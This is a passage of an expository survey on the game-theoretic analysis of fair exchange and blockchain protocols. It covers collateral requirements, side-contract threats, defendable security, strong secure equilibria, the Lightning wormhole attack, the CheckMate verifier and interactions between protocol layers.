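The condition for his collateral on Alice's blockchain is the same with x and y exchanged, and similar conditions apply to Alice. The table shows how much each party must deposit on each blockchain, in addition to the coins for the swap, if both value each set of coins at about $10,000.

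| Limit on external incentives | Coalition makes 10% of blocks | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None expected | $12,222 | $30,000 | $190,000 |
| $5,000 | $17,778 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| $50,000 | $67,778 | $130,000 | $690,000 |

Alice and Bob together need more than $160,000 in collateral to swap $10,000 for $10,000 while guarding against a $5,000 bribe and a coalition that makes half of all blocks. If everyone is honest, they get the collateral back after three blocks on Bob's blockchain and two on Alice's, which would take less than an hour at Bitcoin's speed. If someone drops out, the money stays locked until the refunds become available.

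The parties must choose E in advance, but they may not know who would profit from a failed swap, or by how much. An upper limit is enough, as in rational secret sharing, but a higher limit requires more locked money here, whereas in rational secret sharing it requires more rounds. If an outsider offers more than the limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

The protocol also remains CSP-fair when nobody offers outside payments, provided that the refund waits satisfy the same kind of condition as in Rapidash.

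### Threats that a contract carries out

Players can also alter payoffs without an outsider's money. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study players who publish a contract to act for them in another game. Such a side contract can make an empty threat credible by committing its owner to an action that would otherwise be irrational.

In their example, one player has a coin and can give it to another, who can then set off a nuclear weapon. Without contracts, the owner keeps the coin, because the other player would gain nothing by setting off the weapon. If the other player first publishes a contract that will set off the weapon unless the coin arrives, the owner hands over the coin.

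Landis and Schwartzbach call a game side contract resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can publish side contracts, in any order. They tested two published contracts for selling goods, both of which make honest trade an equilibrium when there are no side contracts.

In the contract by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, the seller publishes a hash of a digital item, and both parties make a deposit. If the buyer rejects what arrives, the contract compares the delivered item's hash with the published one. If the hashes match, the buyer pays the price and loses the deposit; otherwise, the buyer gets all the money back.

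Suppose the price is $100, each deposit is $40 and the item is worth $150 to the buyer, who would gain $50 from an honest sale. The seller publishes a side contract that will send a wrong item unless the buyer has committed, through another side contract, to reject the right one. The buyer agrees, because refusing yields $0, while receiving the right item and rejecting it yields $150 − $100 − $40 = $10.

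The seller gets the same amount from the attack as from an honest sale, and carries it out only because Landis and Schwartzbach assume that players with equally good options choose the one that is worse for others. A deposit above $50 would stop the attack in this simplified version, but not in the full one, where the parties can also submit garbage.

The other contract, by Schwartzbach, uses an oracle to settle disputes and is side contract resilient. The oracle makes the seller's threat less damaging and leaves the seller with no reason to want a different outcome.

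CSP fairness does not cover this kind of attack because it assumes that everyone outside the coalition follows the protocol, and here the threat gives the buyer a reason to deviate. Landis and Schwartzbach show that resilience can be checked efficiently for two players who can see every move, but not for games with more players unless P = NP.

They found a similar weakness in the way blockchains sell space in blocks. Under certain conditions on how much users value their transactions, one user can publish a side contract that secures a place in the next block at almost no cost and makes the others enter a lottery for the remaining places. The users benefit and the producers lose income. Lower fees would also make it cheaper for Bob to bribe producers to keep Alice's claim off the blockchain, since he only has to outbid her fee.

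## 2013–2026: Checking protocols against players with varying preferences

Replayed messages, bribes and side contracts defeated exchange protocols that had equilibrium proofs, because the games in those proofs left out these moves. Since 2013, several groups have looked for a more systematic method. They model a protocol as a finite game that lists every party's moves, specify the parties' preferences, and use an algorithm to check whether a property such as fairness holds in every outcome that rational players could reach. This test is stricter than most of the earlier proofs, which show that following the protocol is one equilibrium but not that every other equilibrium is fair.

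### Whose preferences protect a protocol

The test needs a solution concept, a rule such as Nash equilibrium that picks out the rational combinations of strategies in a game. In *Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols*, Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor leave the choice of rule to the analyst. In their example, Alice and Bob each plan either to sign or to stop. A party gets 3 if only it obtains a signature, 2 if both do, 1 if neither does and 0 if only the other does. The table compares the plain swap, in which Alice goes first, with an exchange through an honest third party, and lists Alice's payoff first.

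| Plans | Plain swap | Exchange through a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice stops, Bob would sign | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice signs, Bob stops | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Both sign | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

As before, the only Nash equilibrium of the plain swap is for both to stop, which is fair but not effective. Under a rule by Halpern and Rong, which suits players who take risks to reach a better joint outcome, both sign, so the swap is fair and effective. With the third party, every combination of choices is fair. Both signing is now a Nash equilibrium, but so is both stopping, because neither party can complete the exchange alone. The exchange is effective only under a stricter rule that discards any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another.

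Considering only rational outcomes does not help a designer who assumes nothing about the payoffs, because a property then has to hold in every run of the protocol, rational or not. Suppose every party gets 0 whatever happens. The payoffs then give no way to distinguish one combination of strategies from another, so a solution concept has to accept all of them or none. The property must hold in every run if it accepts all of them, and the definition requires this as a precaution if it accepts none.

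In defendable security, the designer names a group of defenders, each assumed to prefer any outcome with a given property to any outcome without it. The other players may have any payoffs. The group defends the property if, for all such payoffs, every rational outcome has the property. In the plain swap, Bob alone can defend fairness under Nash equilibrium. The swap is unfair only if Alice signs and Bob stops. If Bob prefers fair outcomes, he does better in that case by signing, whatever Alice's payoffs are.

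Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor (2014), in *On Defendability of Security Properties*, applied this idea to the contract-signing protocol of Asokan and colleagues, with a third party that may stop working at any time. They conclude that the smallest groups that can defend fairness are Bob alone and the third party alone. Bob can defend it by sending his signature as soon as he has Alice's. Alice cannot, because she may send hers and get nothing back. Her case is clear under solution concepts that let her gamble on Bob's reply. Under Nash equilibrium, which the paper also covers, the conclusion about Alice holds only if she has to take part. If she could decline and cared most about fairness, she would send nothing rather than accept an unfair outcome, so no unfair outcome could be an equilibrium.

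If all players are defenders, a property passes the test under Nash equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- From every combination of strategies that violates the property, some player can restore it by changing strategy alone.
- At least one combination that satisfies the property lies on no cycle of such single changes within the property.

If no player can restore the property alone, some payoffs make the violation an equilibrium. If every combination of strategies that satisfies the property lies on a cycle, some payoffs give the players a reason to keep moving around it, so no equilibrium exists. Effectiveness fails in the exchange with the third party because neither Alice nor Bob can restore it alone when both stop.

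An algorithm can check these conditions in polynomial time. For arbitrary groups of defenders and solution concepts, the problem is coNP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

The 2014 paper restates the first condition in terms of outcomes instead of strategies, because several combinations of strategies can produce the same run. This version is too weak. When Alice stops, the run is the same whether or not Bob would have signed. If he would have signed, she could complete the exchange by changing only her own strategy, so the outcome meets the condition. But if he would not have signed, both stopping is still an equilibrium.

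### Alliances that do harm for free

Defenders want the protocol to be fair, but *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) assumes agents with less goodwill. These agents put their own goals first but harm others when this doesn't set back those goals. The designer specifies which outcomes count as harm to each agent, such as giving up an item and getting nothing back. A protocol is safe if no alliance can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. The corresponding solution concept is the strong secure equilibrium, in which no alliance can lower an outsider's payoff without lowering a member's.

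This protects outsiders from more attacks than CSP fairness, which allows an alliance to do harm if it gains nothing, but from fewer than maximin fairness, which also covers alliances that hurt themselves. Because it counts each member's payoff separately, it misses an alliance in which one member takes a loss and another compensates them with a payment.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each have an endless supply of items for the other two. Two of them alone have no safe way to trade, but with three, each in turn acts as the third party for the other two. When Charlie has this role, she could help Alice cheat by passing on Bob's item and holding back Alice's. Bob would then stop trading with both of them. Alice would have gained an item, but Charlie would only have lost her trade with Bob, so she has no reason to help.

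Alice and Charlie must take turns trading with Bob. If he traded with both at once, each could help the other take an item from him. Neither would count as wronged when he stopped trading, because in this model an agent who has taken an item for free accepts the loss of a partner. The trade must also have no known end, since Charlie would lose nothing by helping Alice in the last round. Finally, Alice must not be able to pay Charlie more than her trade with Bob is worth.

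A trusted third party is an agent that treats any wrong to Alice or Bob as a wrong to itself. The network is also an agent. It has no interests and may help any alliance, but it must eventually deliver every message. Without this rule, it could deliver Bob's item to Alice and never deliver hers to Bob, and the third party could do nothing because Alice had already sent it. Brice and colleagues used the same method to model a protocol by Zhou and Gollmann that exchanges a message for a receipt. The definition covers every possible alliance, whereas earlier verification without payoffs required the analyst to work out which alliances to test.

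To check a protocol, the algorithm combines a graph of all its states with a machine that describes the prescribed behaviour. It then searches for two paths through the result. One follows the protocol, and the other branches off where an alliance deviates, leaving an outsider worse off and no member worse off. The difficulty depends on how the analyst writes down the agents' goals:

| Task | Goals marked on the states of the graph | Goals defined by separate automata |
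|---|---|---|
| Check a given protocol | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Decide whether a safe protocol exists | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

All four tasks may take exponential time in the worst case, but checking takes polynomial time when the number of agents is fixed. For goals marked on the graph, the running time contains a factor of 2²ⁿ for n agents, which is 64 for three agents and about a million for ten.

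*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) studies the strong secure equilibrium and four other equilibrium notions. The thesis also examines rational verification, which checks whether one party's fixed strategy guarantees a property against every rational response by the other parties. Some games have no rational response, so every strategy would pass automatically. Brice instead requires the property to hold against every response that is as close to rational as the game allows.

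The thesis also shows that no algorithm can decide whether a Nash equilibrium with given payoffs exists if each player must keep a running balance from falling below zero. The same is true in games of chance where players use random strategies to maximise their average payoff. If all players are instead extremely averse to risk, the problem is solvable but NP-complete.

### Stealing a fee on the Lightning Network

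Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues analysed the Lightning Network, a system of payment channels on top of Bitcoin, in *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (2021). Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob $100 but has no channel with him. Carol, Dave and Erin connect them and charge $1 each. Bob picks a secret and sends Alice its hash. Alice locks $103 for Carol in a hash time-locked contract (HTLC), Carol locks $102 for Dave, Dave $101 for Erin, and Erin $100 for Bob, all under the same hash. Bob reveals the secret to claim his $100, Erin uses it to claim $101 from Dave, and so on back to Alice.

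In the wormhole attack, Erin passes the secret directly to Carol and never claims Dave's $101. Carol claims $103 from Alice, and the two contracts that involve Dave expire. Carol and Erin have received $103 and paid out $100, so they keep $3 instead of $2. Dave has tied up $101 and earned nothing.

According to Rain and colleagues, cryptographic proofs did not reveal this attack because they compare a protocol with an ideal world that must allow every possible behaviour, including this one. The proofs do not cover whether anyone profits from the behaviour.

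Rain, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security*, describe a program that searches for such attacks automatically. It tests four properties:

- **Weak immunity.** Nobody who follows the protocol ends with a loss, whatever the others do.
- **Weaker immunity.** The same, except that very small losses, such as inconvenience, do not count.
- **Collusion resilience.** No group gains by deviating while the others follow the protocol.
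- **Practicality.** No player gains by leaving the intended path at any point, if everyone acts in their own interest from then on.

CheckMate lets the analyst enter payoffs as letters instead of numbers, with conditions such as "the fee is above zero". It represents every possible action as a true-or-false variable, and a solver then looks for strategies that satisfy the property for all permitted payoffs. Where the answer depends on which of two payoffs is larger, CheckMate examines both cases. If the property fails, CheckMate can list the attack and the weakest extra condition on the payoffs that would prevent it.

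The last stage of the Lightning payment, with five players, has a game tree of 36,113 nodes, which CheckMate analysed in 11 seconds. The protocol is practical and has weaker immunity, but it is not collusion-resilient because of the wormhole attack. No extra condition on the payoffs fixes this, because stealing any positive fee is profitable. The designers would have to change the protocol itself. Neither Carol nor Erin can carry out the attack alone, so a test of deviations by single players would have missed it.

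### When the layers interact

A protocol can pass such a test and still fail on a real blockchain. In *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025) model the application, the network and the block producers as separate games and then combine them. They prove that if neither of two protocols gives any player or coalition a reason to deviate, running them together doesn't either, provided that each player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two protocols and no action in one changes the terms of the other. A swap made of two Rapidash exchanges does not meet these conditions, because the same secret opens both.

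Even a single HTLC in a payment channel can fail. Suppose Alice owes Bob $1,000 under an HTLC, and he knows the secret. He is supposed to show it to her so that they can update their balances without using the blockchain. If she refuses to update them, he can publish his claim. This threat deters her from refusing if block producers always include his claim.

Now suppose that one producer makes 30 per cent of all blocks and the others are too small to hold out for a larger fee. Bob offers a $5 fee on his claim, and Alice offers almost the whole $1,000 as the fee on her refund. When the large producer makes the fourth-last block before the refund opens, its chance of also making the next three blocks and the one with the refund is 0.3⁴, or 0.81 per cent. Alice's fee is then worth about $8.10 to the producer, so it leaves out Bob's claim. One block earlier, her fee is worth only $2.43, so the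 producer includes the claim. In the last four blocks, Alice gains by refusing to cooperate, because Bob has to pay a higher fee or risk losing the money. He can avoid this by insisting on a longer deadline and claiming early.

A party who forwards a payment depends on two such contracts, one incoming and one outgoing. Avarikioti and colleagues show that the forwarder is at risk if the incoming contract's safe period ends more than one block before the outgoing contract's.

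The choice of blockchain model can also lower the collateral a protocol needs. In a CRAB channel, each party posts extra collateral, which a block producer can collect if that party tries to close the channel with an outdated balance. If two producers each make half of all blocks, the collateral must exceed half of the disputed amount. If one producer makes 30 per cent of blocks and the others each make a small share, 1 per cent of the disputed amount is enough when the cheater has to wait four blocks for the money.

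The network layer can remove a trader's entire gain. Suppose a trader offers up to $1,000 for an asset that costs $980. The trade by itself would leave the trader $20 ahead, but a block producer who sees the order can buy first, push the price up to $1,000 and sell after the trader buys. The producer keeps the $20 unless the trader can send the order privately to a producer who would not do this.

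### Moves and motives outside the model

All of these methods check only the moves and preferences that the analyst puts in the model. Rain, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025), in *Game Modeling of Blockchain Protocols*, compared two models of how a Lightning channel closes. An earlier game tree, built by hand, had 221 nodes, while one that a program generated from a list of possible actions had 2,131. The hand-built model left out moves such as Bob answering Alice's proposal to close the channel with his own. CheckMate gave the same result for both models, but the missing moves could have hidden an attack.

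More complete models soon become too large. The game tree for the full routing protocol has 21,688 nodes with three players and more than 144 million with four. To limit tree size, Rain and colleagues let each player share the secret with others only once. They also assume that Bob delivers the goods if he shares the secret. The players move in a fixed order, see all earlier moves and never act at random. Representing a price change that no player controls requires extending the model with actions that are available only under certain conditions.

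Brice and colleagues also assume that every player sees everything that happens. They argue that secrecy and random choices make an attack unlikely but not impossible, so an analyst should assume the attacker always guesses right. The protocols that hide the real round would fail by this standard, even though a player gains nothing on average by cheating in them. A failed check therefore does not always mean that a player has a reason to cheat.

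Even a successful check can miss attacks. As Avarikioti and colleagues point out, CheckMate does not model the layers beneath a protocol, so it would not detect the producer who leaves out Bob's claim. It would also miss a rival who pays Alice to ruin the exchange, unless the analyst had added that payment to the game. Using letters for the payoffs does not help, because the formulas contain only the payments the analyst thought of.
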